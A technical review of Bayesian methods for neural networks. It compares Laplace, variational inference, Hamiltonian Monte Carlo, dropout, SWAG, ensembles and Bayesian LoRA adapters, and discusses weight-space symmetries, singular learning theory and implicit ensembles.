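For a network with 10 million weights, the Hessian H has 10¹⁴ entries, which would take 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Practitioners therefore simplify it. The Kronecker-factored approximation treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that replaces 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries with about 34 million. A last-layer Laplace approximation keeps the earlier layers fixed. With 512 features and ten classes, only 5,120 weights remain uncertain, and their full Hessian has 26 million entries.

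The exact Hessian may also have negative curvature in some directions, because training rarely ends at a perfect minimum, and negative curvature would imply a negative variance. David (2025), in *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, recommends the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, a common substitute that cannot have negative curvature.

The Laplace approximation typically gets the shape of the posterior wrong. Good weight settings often lie along curved valleys, partly because many of them compute the same function, and the Gaussian's ellipsoid cannot bend to follow them. An ellipsoid as long as the valley includes settings where the network fits badly, while one short enough to stay inside misses most of the good settings. This is one reason networks sampled from the Gaussian often fit the data poorly. The usual remedy is to replace the network with its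 linear approximation around ŵ, so that a Gaussian over weights gives a Gaussian over scores and one can use the probit formula.

David's method instead follows the valley. It takes small steps in the flattest direction, corrects each step to keep the loss low, and samples weights from a tube around the resulting path. With ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, it matched the calibration of deep ensembles on CIFAR-100 using a fifth as much training. However, it starts from one trained network and samples from only one valley.

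### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the integral into an optimisation problem. One chooses a family of simple distributions q(w), usually Gaussians, and searches for the one closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q log(q/p), which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Nobody can calculate the divergence from the posterior directly, but Bayes' rule gives

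log p(D) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w | D)),

where E_q is the average over draws from q. The left side doesn't depend on q, so anything that raises the sum of the first two terms must lower the third by the same amount. The first two terms are the evidence lower bound, and neither contains the posterior.

The first term rewards fitting the data and the second penalises moving away from the prior. For one weight with a Gaussian q of mean μ and standard deviation τ, and a Gaussian prior of standard deviation s, the penalty is

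log(s/τ) + (τ² + μ²)/(2s²) − ½.

The μ² term is ordinary weight decay. The logarithmic term goes to infinity as τ goes to zero, which stops q from shrinking to a single weight setting.

Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell and colleagues proposed in 2015, optimises this bound with the usual tools for training networks. For each weight it stores a mean μ and a number ρ, and computes the standard deviation as τ = log(1 + e^ρ), which is always positive. At each step it draws ε from a standard normal distribution and uses the weight w = μ + τε to make predictions. Since w is a smooth function of μ and ρ, the gradient of the loss can be used to update both. The method learns twice as many values as ordinary training does.

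The usual choice of q is a mean-field Gaussian, which is too narrow because it treats all weights as independent. Suppose the data mainly determine the sum of two weights, and in the true posterior each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9. The best independent Gaussian then gives each weight a variance of only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Because of its direction, the divergence also penalises q heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but much less for missing a peak, so a single Gaussian fitted to two distant peaks usually covers only one of them.

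Some common settings keep q close to one network from the start. On ImageNet, *probly* centres both the prior and the initial q on the weights of a trained network, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the prior and 0.001 for the initial q. The resulting q can hardly represent uncertainty about whether a very different network would have fitted the data equally well.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

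Markov chain Monte Carlo methods don't assume a shape for the posterior. They walk through weight space in such a way that, in the long run, the share of time spent in each place equals its posterior probability. Neal applied the Hamiltonian version to neural networks in 1995. It treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape of height U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w). To get the next sample, one does the following:

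1. Draw a random momentum r from a standard normal, one number per weight.
2. Let the ball roll for a fixed number of small steps of size h. Each step changes r by −(h/2)∇U(w), then w by hr, then r by −(h/2)∇U(w) again.
3. Add up the total energy, U(w) + ‖r‖²/2, before and after. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, e^(energy before − energy after)), and otherwise keep the old ones.

If the steps were infinitely small, the energy would stay constant and the method would accept every move. The test in the third step corrects for the error that finite steps cause, which makes the method exact in the limit of infinitely many samples.

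Each small step needs the gradient over the entire training set. With 100 steps per sample, 500 samples take 50,000 passes through the data, whereas *probly* trains its ordinary CIFAR-10 network in 200 passes. A related method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, needs less computation but is somewhat less accurate. It estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time and adds noise to each update.

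The method's characteristic error arises because any real chain is finite. Neighbouring samples resemble each other, and a chain may stay in one region for a very long time because it rarely has enough momentum to cross the low-probability weights between regions. Researchers therefore run several chains from different starting points. Despite this error, they usually check methods that need less computation against this one, and some have run it for an image network on hundreds of specialised chips.

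### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common way to reduce overfitting. During training, it sets each unit's output to zero with probability p, drawn afresh each time, and scales up the remaining outputs to compensate. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed leaving it on, making M predictions with different random units removed, and averaging them. They showed that this is a kind of variational inference in which q consists of the trained weights with random parts set to zero. The method needs no additional training, and many existing networks already use dropout, so it is one of the easiest to adopt.

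The drawback is that the spread of q depends on the dropout rate, which a person usually picks in advance. In the one-weight example, a rate of 0.5 means that the weight is 0 half the time and twice its trained value the other half. At a very large x, these two weights give predictions of 0.5 and 1, which average 0.75. The average is the same after four data points or four million. A true posterior would narrow as consistent data came in, and the average would rise towards 1. Deep ensembles narrow in this way, which is why Wilson and Izmailov consider them closer to Bayesian inference than dropout.

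### SWAG

Maddox and colleagues introduced SWAG, short for Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian, in 2019. It uses the bouncing of SGD around a good solution to estimate the spread of the posterior there. After ordinary training, one continues with a fairly large step size and records the weights at regular intervals. Their mean w̄ becomes the centre of a Gaussian. The variance of each weight over the recorded points fills a diagonal matrix V, and the last K deviations from the mean form the columns of a matrix R. The approximate posterior is

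N(w̄, ½V + RRᵀ/(2(K − 1))).

The second part of the covariance captures correlations between weights, which a mean-field Gaussian leaves out, but only in the K directions that the deviations span. The width of the Gaussian depends on the step size and noise of SGD, so it matches the posterior only as well as SGD does. SWAG can also require a lot of memory. In a test in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026), it stored 208 million numbers for a small text network with 9.9 million weights.

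### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble replaces the integral by a plain average over M separately trained networks:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | x, wₘ).

Many papers present deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian rival to the methods above. Wilson and Izmailov object that none of the methods computes the posterior exactly, so they should be compared by how closely they approximate the Bayesian model average. For this, Wilson and Izmailov want weight settings that fit well and predict differently, rather than faithful posterior samples, and they think a handful of independent training runs is a good choice. True posterior samples might even be worse, because some could be nearly redundant.

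Suppose the posterior has two equally probable regions. Networks in the first give "cat" a probability of about 0.9 and networks in the second about 0.3, so the correct average is about 0.6. A hundred samples from the first region average about 0.9, however well they represent that region, while two networks, one from each region, average about 0.6.

A deep ensemble also fails to capture the spread within a region. In the one-weight example the posterior has only one peak, so every training run ends at w = 1.04. An ensemble of any size would give 0.995 at x = 5 with no disagreement among its members, whereas the Laplace approximation, which takes much less compute, gives 0.88. The case for ensembles therefore depends on the claim that, in real networks, differences between regions matter more than differences within them.

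### One region or several

*Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) provided the main early evidence for that claim. The paper compared the weights and predictions of networks from separate random starts, from different moments of the same training run, and from sampling around a single solution by methods including dropout and Gaussian approximations. Networks from separate starts made clearly different predictions, while those from a single run, or from sampling around its solution, made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart. The paper proposed this as an explanation for why deep ensembles had done better than variational methods, especially under distribution shift.

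Wilson and Izmailov compared the averages themselves, using ten Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains of 500 samples each as the reference for a small regression problem. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to the reference, while mean-field variational inference was overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data. Adding networks to the ensemble kept improving the match, but drawing more variational samples made almost no difference. They also report a larger test with an image network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on damaged images. Deep ensembles again agreed with the reference much better than mean-field variational inference did, and about as well as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics did.

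The next table sets out which methods reach more than one region, and what each costs compared with training one ordinary network.

| Method | Main cost | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | One training run, plus the curvature | One |
| Mean-field variational inference | One run with twice as many learned numbers | Usually one |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Often hundreds of runs | Several in theory, often one per chain |
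| Monte Carlo dropout | One run, then many passes per prediction | One |
| SWAG | One extended run, plus many stored copies of the weights | One |
| Deep ensemble | One run per member | Several |
| MultiSWAG | One SWAG run per region | Several |

Wilson and Izmailov introduced MultiSWAG in 2020. It runs SWAG from several random starts and averages over the resulting Gaussians, so it covers the spread both within and between regions of weight space. Wilson and Izmailov report that it improves on deep ensembles.

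### Low-rank posteriors

Most work on larger networks tries to reduce the number of weights that need a distribution. Toure and Stephens write each m × n weight matrix as a product W = ABᵀ, where A is m × r and B is n × r, with r small. They then run Bayes by Backprop on A and B. A mean-field Gaussian on the two factors needs 2r(m + n) numbers instead of the 2mn needed for W, which for a 256 × 512 matrix with r = 16 is 24,576 instead of 262,144.

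The entries of A and B are independent under q, but weights in the same row or column of W are dependent because they share factors. This restores some of the correlations that a mean-field Gaussian on W leaves out. However, q gives zero probability to every matrix of rank higher than r, and those make up practically all of weight space. The approach makes sense if trained weight matrices are close to low rank, and Toure and Stephens found this to be roughly true of the networks they examined.

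In one test, they trained a small language network to tell positive from negative film reviews, then mixed in news articles to see whether disagreement would identify the articles. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | Learned numbers | Training time | Accuracy | AUROC for news |
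|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank variational | 1.5 million | 8 min | 80.6% | 0.640 |
| Mean-field variational | 19.8 million | 23 min | 75.2% | 0.622 |
| Ensemble of five | 49.6 million | 65 min | 82.5% | 0.657 |

The low-rank posterior gives most of the ensemble's benefit in about an eighth of the training time, though an AUROC of 0.64 or 0.66 is not very useful for spotting news articles among film reviews. In another test, networks trained to predict deaths among adults in intensive care were then given the records of newborns. The low-rank posterior separated the two groups best, with an AUROC of 0.802 compared with 0.738 for the ensemble, but the ensemble was better at predicting which adults would die.

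### Bayesian adapters for language models

Most researchers can't train even a low-rank posterior from scratch for a language model with billions of weights, so they start from a trained model and put a distribution over a small addition to it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way to adapt a model to a particular task, freezes each original matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, which makes the new matrix W₀ + BA. With 4,096 inputs and outputs and a rank of 8, B and A together have 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. A Bayesian adapter keeps a posterior over only the numbers in B and A.

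The methods for doing this are versions of those above:

- *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) applies a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation to a trained adapter. One of the two curvature matrices for each adapter matrix is about as large as W₀ itself, so the method has to compress it further.
- BLoB runs Bayes by Backprop on A and learns a single value for each entry of B.
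- ScalaBL inserts r random numbers between B and A, so it has only r variances to learn for each matrix. The paper that introduced it, *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), criticises the Laplace version for its use of memory and for needing gradients at prediction time.
- *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds Gaussian noise to a finished adapter and searches for the largest amount that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a set tolerance.

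All of these methods keep the original weights fixed, so the posterior covers the uncertainty about the correction that remains after fine-tuning, but not uncertainty about what the model learned before. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead applies the Kronecker-factored curvature directly to a trained model, without fine-tuning an adapter.

In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that their method cut expected calibration error by up to 84% on models with 7 to 30 billion weights, and that training took about 1.2 times the resources of ordinary LoRA. They compared it with adapters that have no correction for overconfidence. A much simpler correction is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data.

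Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared temperature scaling with the main methods on models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that earlier papers often used, temperature scaling was about as good as BLoB and the training-free method. They argue that such tests are too easy to show a difference, because the model can already answer most of the questions. On ARC-Challenge, a similar set, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%.

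On Winogrande, a test of common sense, the Bayesian methods did better with small training sets, but this advantage disappeared as the sets grew. They also helped in choosing which examples to label next based on the model's uncertainty, except for the Laplace version, perhaps because its curvature estimate is poor with so few examples. When Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical images, ordinary adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers, while most Bayesian ones became less confident. Temperature scaling was also competitive on these images, with a tenth as many passes per prediction.

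They found that samples from the better approximations often beat an ensemble of ten adapters, the reverse of the usual result for networks trained from scratch. All ten adapters modify the same pretrained model, so they may not differ enough to give an ensemble its usual advantage.

### How the methods compare on images

The benchmark in *probly*, from November 2026, compares many of these methods under the same conditions, but has no results for SWAG or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It uses ten networks for the deep ensemble and 100 samples for dropout and the variational methods. "Selective" in the table is the accuracy after discarding the network's most uncertain predictions, averaged over all discard rates. "Near" and "far" are AUROCs for detecting images from unfamiliar classes that resemble the training classes (near) or look quite different from them (far).

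| Method | CIFAR-10 selective | Near | Far | ImageNet selective | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.990 | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace | 0.993 | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Variational last layer | 0.994 | 0.812 | 0.861 | 0.917 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
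| Deep ensemble | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble is the only method in the table that detects unfamiliar images better than a single network does. The four methods that stay in one region of weight space all do worse. A single network makes one prediction per image, with no disagreement to measure, so its figures must reflect how spread out its predicted probabilities are.

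On ImageNet, the Laplace approximation detects unfamiliar images as well as the ensemble does. This may be because *probly* trains the ensemble differently there. On CIFAR-10 each member has its own random start, but on ImageNet all ten start from the same pretrained weights and differ only through the randomness of SGD, so they may well end up in the same region of weight space. This is only a guess, since the two tests also use different networks and images. It is consistent with a more extreme case on CIFAR-10, in which ten members share every layer except the last and their disagreement detects unfamiliar images no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.502 and 0.498.

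How disagreement is measured matters about as much as the method. One measure for the same ten networks takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class, then computes the gap between the smallest and largest entropy those ranges allow. On CIFAR-10, this raises the ensemble's AUROC for far images from 0.928 to 0.952, a bigger improvement than going from a single network to the ensemble.

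Epistemic uncertainty gives worse results when used to choose which examples to label, although this is supposed to be its natural use. On a synthetic dataset with five classes, *probly* started with 100 labelled examples and added 100 in each of 15 rounds. A single network with randomly picked examples had an average accuracy of 0.875 over the rounds. Picking the examples with the highest epistemic uncertainty gave 0.783 for the deep ensemble, 0.655 for dropout, 0.574 for Laplace and 0.316 for the mean-field posterior. Some of this may reflect how badly the methods predict from so few labels, rather than which examples they select. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble did better, with 0.843 compared with 0.794 for a single network and random picks. Most of that lead came from ten networks being more accurate than one, since an ensemble with random picks did as well as a single network using the images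 that were hardest for it to classify.

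## The view that many weight settings are one model

All the methods above choose weight settings, but anyone who uses a network sees only its outputs. On this view, two weight settings that give the same output for every possible input are one model, because no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell them apart. Models in a posterior are then counted as distinct functions, so a posterior that covers infinitely many weight settings may contain only one model.

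### Three changes that keep the function

The first change is reordering the hidden units, which gives M! copies for a layer of M distinct units. In a deeper network, these counts multiply across layers, so two hidden layers of ten units each give about 1.3 × 10¹³ copies of every solution. The likelihood is the same for every copy, and so is a Gaussian prior that treats all units alike. The posterior therefore consists of identical copies with equal probability. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2024), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, illustrated this with 10,000 separately trained networks of two hidden units. When they plotted the output weights, the main cluster appeared twice, once for each ordering, and the duplicate disappeared when they sorted the units.

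Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by any positive factor s and dividing its outgoing weights by s leaves the network's output unchanged. But it does change the weight decay penalty. If the squared incoming weights add up to A and the squared outgoing weights to B, the penalty is proportional to s²A + B/s², which is smallest when the two terms are equal. Only that scaling can be at the exact peak of the posterior. Laurent and colleagues proved that a whole network also has a single best scaling, but the small image networks they trained with weight decay never reached it. They attribute this to the noise of SGD, which is stronger than the pull towards the best scaling.

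A unit can be split in two if the network has a spare unit. For example, a unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2 outputs 4 × max(x, 0). Two units can replace it, one with both weights equal to 1.2 and the other with both equal to 1.6, because 1.2² + 1.6² = 4. The squared weights add up to 8 before and after the split, so weight decay penalizes both settings equally. In general, a unit that takes over a share c of the original's output has the original's weights multiplied by √c, and the shares can take any values that add up to one.

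### A network with two weights

The smallest example is f(x) = w₁w₂x. The data can determine only the slope w₁w₂. If the true slope is 1, the weight pairs (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−4, −0.25) all give the same function, and all such pairs together form the two branches of a hyperbola.

Suppose both weights have a standard normal prior. As the data grow without limit, the posterior concentrates on the hyperbola, but not on any single point of it. The variances of the slope and of every prediction go to zero, while the variance of w₁ approaches 1.43, up from 1 under the prior. Most of this variance comes from not knowing the sign of the weights. Among the pairs with positive weights, the variance of w₁ is 0.23. In the limit we know the function exactly, but we couldn't tell from the spread of each weight alone that we had learned anything from the data.

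### What remains with unlimited data

Rügamer works out the same effect for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a Gaussian prior. Each network has M hidden units, and the true function needs M* of them. He assumes that M is at least M*, that none of the true function's units is redundant, and that the inputs fill some region of space rather than lying on a line or surface within it.

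If M equals M*, the posterior ends up assigning probability 1/M! to each ordering of the same units. A deep ensemble approaches the same distribution, so it gives the correct posterior in this special case. If M is larger than M*, several units can share the contribution of one true unit, and the posterior stays spread over a continuous range of shares. The shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, which describes shares that add up to one, with parameter (p + 1)/2, where p is the number of inputs. With five inputs and two units sharing the contribution of one, each unit's share has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19, and more data won't reduce that spread.

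To check this, Rügamer generated noisy data from a network with five inputs and five hidden units. He fitted networks with 5, 10, 20 and 40 hidden units to between 64 and 16,384 examples, and drew posterior samples with a variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For the networks with five hidden units, the predictions converged on the true function as the data grew, while the variance of the weights across all orderings stayed flat. Within a single ordering, that variance shrank towards zero, so the remaining variance came entirely from permutation. In the wider networks, the shares closely matched the predicted distribution. The chains almost never moved from one ordering to another, but this doesn't harm the predictions because the reordered copies all predict the same thing.

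In his comparison with deep ensembles, the two methods' errors converged as more data determined the function more fully. With ten hidden units and 64 examples, averaging over posterior samples gave a prediction error of 0.225, compared with 0.269 for an ensemble. With 2,048 examples, the errors were 0.201 and 0.202.

### Whether the leftover spread is epistemic uncertainty

Rügamer calls the leftover spread irreducible epistemic uncertainty, although "epistemic" usually describes uncertainty that more data would reduce. The mutual information from the first section would be zero here, because all the remaining weight settings make the same predictions. He therefore proposes adding the variance of the weights to the measure.

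His practical argument is that some procedures work directly on weights. One of them, elastic weight consolidation, trains a network on a second task while penalising changes to weights that seem important for the first. In a network with 20 hidden units where five would be enough, the standard method overstated the importance of groups of equivalent units about sevenfold. Correcting for this lowered the error on the second task by about 0.125. The spread can also mislead people checking whether sampling chains have converged, because chains in different copies look far apart even when their predictions agree.

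These are good reasons to keep track of the spread, but "epistemic" still seems the wrong word for it. In the two-weight example, no fact about the world would determine whether w₁ is really 1 or 2, because the data came from a slope. The only choice left is how to write the function down. Rügamer also uses "non-identifiability", which describes this better, and he agrees that working with functions largely avoids the problem.

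These symmetries do not reduce a real posterior to one function. D'Amour and colleagues' networks often disagreed about the same photograph, and reordering, rescaling or splitting cannot cause such disagreements. Laurent and colleagues also found that separately trained networks reach different functions. The posterior of a large network is better pictured as many functions, each computed by many weight settings.

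### Singular learning theory

Some functions occupy much more of weight space than others, and singular learning theory, founded by Watanabe, describes how this affects the posterior. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) defines a statistical model as regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best parameters. All other models are singular, including neural networks. As data accumulate, the posterior of a regular model approaches a Gaussian, but that of a singular model generally doesn't.

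The theory's main result concerns the free energy F, which is the negative logarithm of the evidence p(D). For n training examples,

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss per example at the best weight setting and λ is the learning coefficient. A lower free energy means a higher evidence.

The formula comes from estimating the volume of weight settings with near-minimal loss. Suppose the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ. A loss ε above the minimum reduces a setting's likelihood by a factor of about e^(nε), so only settings within about 1/n of the minimum contribute much to the evidence. Their volume is roughly n^(−λ), which makes the evidence about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the formula.

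So λ measures how quickly the good region shrinks as we require a better fit. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. In a regular model with d weights, λ is d/2, because each weight contributes one half. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance moved contributes a quarter, and one that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. The table gives four cases with two weights. The first and last come from Lau and colleagues, and the second from *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026).

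| Loss above the minimum | Volume within ε shrinks like | λ | Half the number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | ε | 1 | 1 |
| (w₁ + w₂)² | √ε | 1/2 | 1 |
| (w₁w₂ − 1)² | √ε | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | fourth root of ε | 1/4 | 1 |

The third row is the network f(x) = w₁w₂x with a true slope of 1. The larger version replaces the two weights with matrices, W₂W₁x, and has d inputs, d outputs and r hidden units. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) gives its λ as r(2d − r)/2. When d and r are both 100, the network has 20,000 weights but λ is 5,000, half that of a regular model with the same number of weights.

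*Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) points out that a continuous symmetry lowers λ by creating flat directions, while a finite one, such as reordering, only multiplies the volume by a constant and leaves λ unchanged. The paper derives the same formula for the query and key matrices in an attention head, the part of a transformer that determines which other positions to draw information from. For a head with 4,096 inputs and 128 dimensions, the formula gives a λ of 516,096, only 1.6% below half the number of weights (524,288). So if λ is far below half the number of weights in a large network, most of the difference must come from weights that the solution barely uses, rather than from symmetries that every solution has.

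Watanabe proved the formula under conditions that real networks often don't meet. The loss must be an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and the kink in a ReLU unit generally breaks this. Another condition can fail unless some weight setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. The formula therefore suggests what to expect from a language model but isn't proven for one.

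### When the posterior changes its mind

The formula also applies separately to the region around each solution in one network. Suppose that solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50, while solution B has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 100. B fits better but occupies much less of weight space. The difference between their free energies is

F_A − F_B = 0.01n − 50 log n.

| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Posterior favours |
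|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 445 | 781 | A |
| 10,000 | 1,461 | 1,821 | A |
| 54,500 | 5,995 | 5,996 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 10,576 | 10,151 | B |

The posterior favours A until there are about 54,500 examples and B after that. The change is abrupt because the odds are e to the power of the difference. At 50,000 examples the odds are more than 10¹⁷ to 1 for A, and at 60,000 they are more than 10²¹ to 1 for B. Except near the crossing point, the Bayesian model average is effectively the prediction of a single solution. The exact crossing point is less certain because the formula leaves out smaller terms. If these differed by 10 between A and B, the crossing point would move by about 1,100 examples.

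If A and B had the same loss, the posterior would favour A however large n became. *Patterning* (2026) uses λ this way, to determine which of several equally good algorithms the posterior favours. This is MacKay's built-in Occam's razor, applied to solutions within one network instead of to different architectures.

Training may not follow these odds, because SGD may stay with the first good solution it finds. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to treat the neighbourhood of a trained weight setting as its own small Bayesian model and use that model to study the network.

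### Estimating λ in real networks

Mathematicians know the exact λ for only a few kinds of network, such as deep linear ones. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds on λ for three-layer networks. For larger networks, researchers have to estimate λ.

The standard estimator is that of Lau and colleagues. Starting from trained weights w*, it moves around nearby weight settings by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, with a pull back towards w*, and records how much the loss rises on average:

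estimated λ = (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at w*).

For 50,000 examples, n / log n is about 4,620, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives an estimated λ of about 46. The division by log n comes from Watanabe, who showed that sampling from a suitably flattened posterior recovers the λ log n term even when the true distribution is unknown. When Lau and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10, larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimated λ and raised test accuracy, even though most of the networks reached a training loss near zero.

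Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, applied the estimator to Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion weights. If a good region is large, it should be possible to store the weights less precisely without leaving it. At many points in training, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss had risen by 0.5, then compared the number of values left with the estimated λ. Over much of training, the two rose together almost linearly (R² = 0.98). This is good evidence that the estimates reflect a real property of the network, but weaker evidence that they equal λ, because Urdshals and colleagues left some points in training out of the fit and say that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and are probably some way from the true values.

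In a Pythia model with a billion weights, Ji and colleagues found that the usual sampler moved individual weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the neighbourhood of the trained network. When they pulled the sampler towards the trained weights strongly enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the prior. They then measured single components within a region where the predictions stay the same. Ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate, which kept growing as they counted flatter and flatter directions and never settled. Methods that avoid long sampling runs may help. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses a small number of samples to measure the volume of weight space in which a network's outputs stay nearly the same.

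### Same outputs, different insides

One objection to counting functions rather than weight settings is that no one can test a network on every possible input. Two networks may give the same outputs on every tested input but work differently inside, and so behave differently later. Urdshals and colleagues note that a network can reach the same loss by memorising its training data or by finding a general solution, and that telling these apart would help to predict how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs. The essay *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* gives comparing models that behave alike on a set of tests as one reason to measure complexity.

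The reply is that networks that agree on every test can still be different functions. For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = x + max(x − 10, 0) agree on every input up to 10, but at x = 20 the first gives 20 and the second gives 30. If we test only inputs below 10, we can't tell which function we have. This is ordinary epistemic uncertainty, which one test above 10 could remove. Mingard and colleagues' experiment had the same limit, since it told functions apart only by their outputs on 100 test images.

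The reply is correct, but it means that testing alone can't establish that two weight settings of a large network give the same function. That requires an argument based on the weights, such as one from the symmetries above. Looking inside the network can also suggest which untested inputs to try.

Networks that agree on every input can give different outputs after the same further training. In the two-weight example, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give a slope of 1. A small step of gradient descent changes the slope in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. After one step on the same new example with the same learning rate, the second network's slope has moved about 50 times as far as the first's.

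## The view that one network is an average of many sub-models

Many weight settings can compute the same function. Other researchers claim nearly the opposite, that a single weight setting contains many smaller models and outputs their average. Such a set of sub-models is usually called an implicit ensemble.

Any network's output can be written as an average of the outputs of other models. For example, a probability of 0.7 for "cat" is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, and anyone can make up two models that give those numbers. The view is informative only if the sub-models are parts of the network that predict well alone, differ from one another, and have outputs that average to the output of the whole network.

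### Dropout

The idea became popular with *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which introduced dropout and described it as a very efficient way of averaging models. A network with 20 hidden units has 2²⁰, or about a million, sub-networks, one for each choice of which units to keep. Each training step picks one at random and trains it. Because the sub-networks share weights, the step changes many others too. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) describe this in *Dropout* as sampling from an exponential number of "thinned" networks.

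After training with a dropout rate of one half, engineers usually keep all the units and halve their outgoing weights, which resembles averaging the sub-networks' predictions. Suppose a unit adds 4 to the score of "cat" over "dog" when it is present. The sub-network with the unit gives "cat" a probability of σ(4) = 0.98, and the one without it gives σ(0) = 0.5. Halving the weight gives σ(2) = 0.88. This is the geometric mean of the two predictions, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The odds are 55 to 1 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean is 7.4 to 1. The ordinary mean of the probabilities would be 0.74. Halving the weights matches the geometric mean exactly in a network without hidden layers, and *Maxout Networks* (2013) points out that the match stays exact with several linear layers. With nonlinear units it is an approximation.

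In *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) compared error rates to test how well a full network with halved weights approximates the average of its sub-networks. They trained 50 networks on each of seven two-class tasks, using networks small enough that they could run all 2²⁰ sub-networks of each. The error rate with halved weights did not differ significantly from that of the exact geometric mean, and switching to the ordinary mean never changed the error rate by more than 0.75 percentage points.

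It is less clear that the sub-networks are models in their own right. A network with 1,000 hidden units has about 10³⁰¹ sub-networks, almost none of which receive a training step. Warde-Farley and colleagues therefore trained 360 separate networks on handwritten digits, each with its own fixed set of missing units. Together these had an error rate of 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for one network trained with dropout. The comparison is a little unfair, since they had tuned the training settings for dropout, but it suggests that sharing weights helps beyond what averaging alone provides. Random noise alone doesn't explain the benefit. When they kept the same random omissions but trained each sub-network to improve the joint prediction instead of its own, the result was no better than ordinary training.

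Halving the weights also merges the sub-networks into one prediction and so hides their disagreement, which Monte Carlo dropout recovers by running them separately.

### Paths through a residual network

A residual network adds the output of each block of layers to the block's input. With two blocks f₁ and f₂ and an input y₀, the result is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)).

With two blocks, information can pass through both, either one or neither, which makes four paths, and with n blocks there are 2ⁿ. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested whether the paths depend on each other by deleting blocks from a trained network. In VGG, an older design without shortcuts, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance. In a residual network with 110 layers in 54 blocks, deleting one block made no noticeable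 difference, unless it was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting more blocks, or swapping their order, raised the error smoothly. They also found that most of the training signal came through paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

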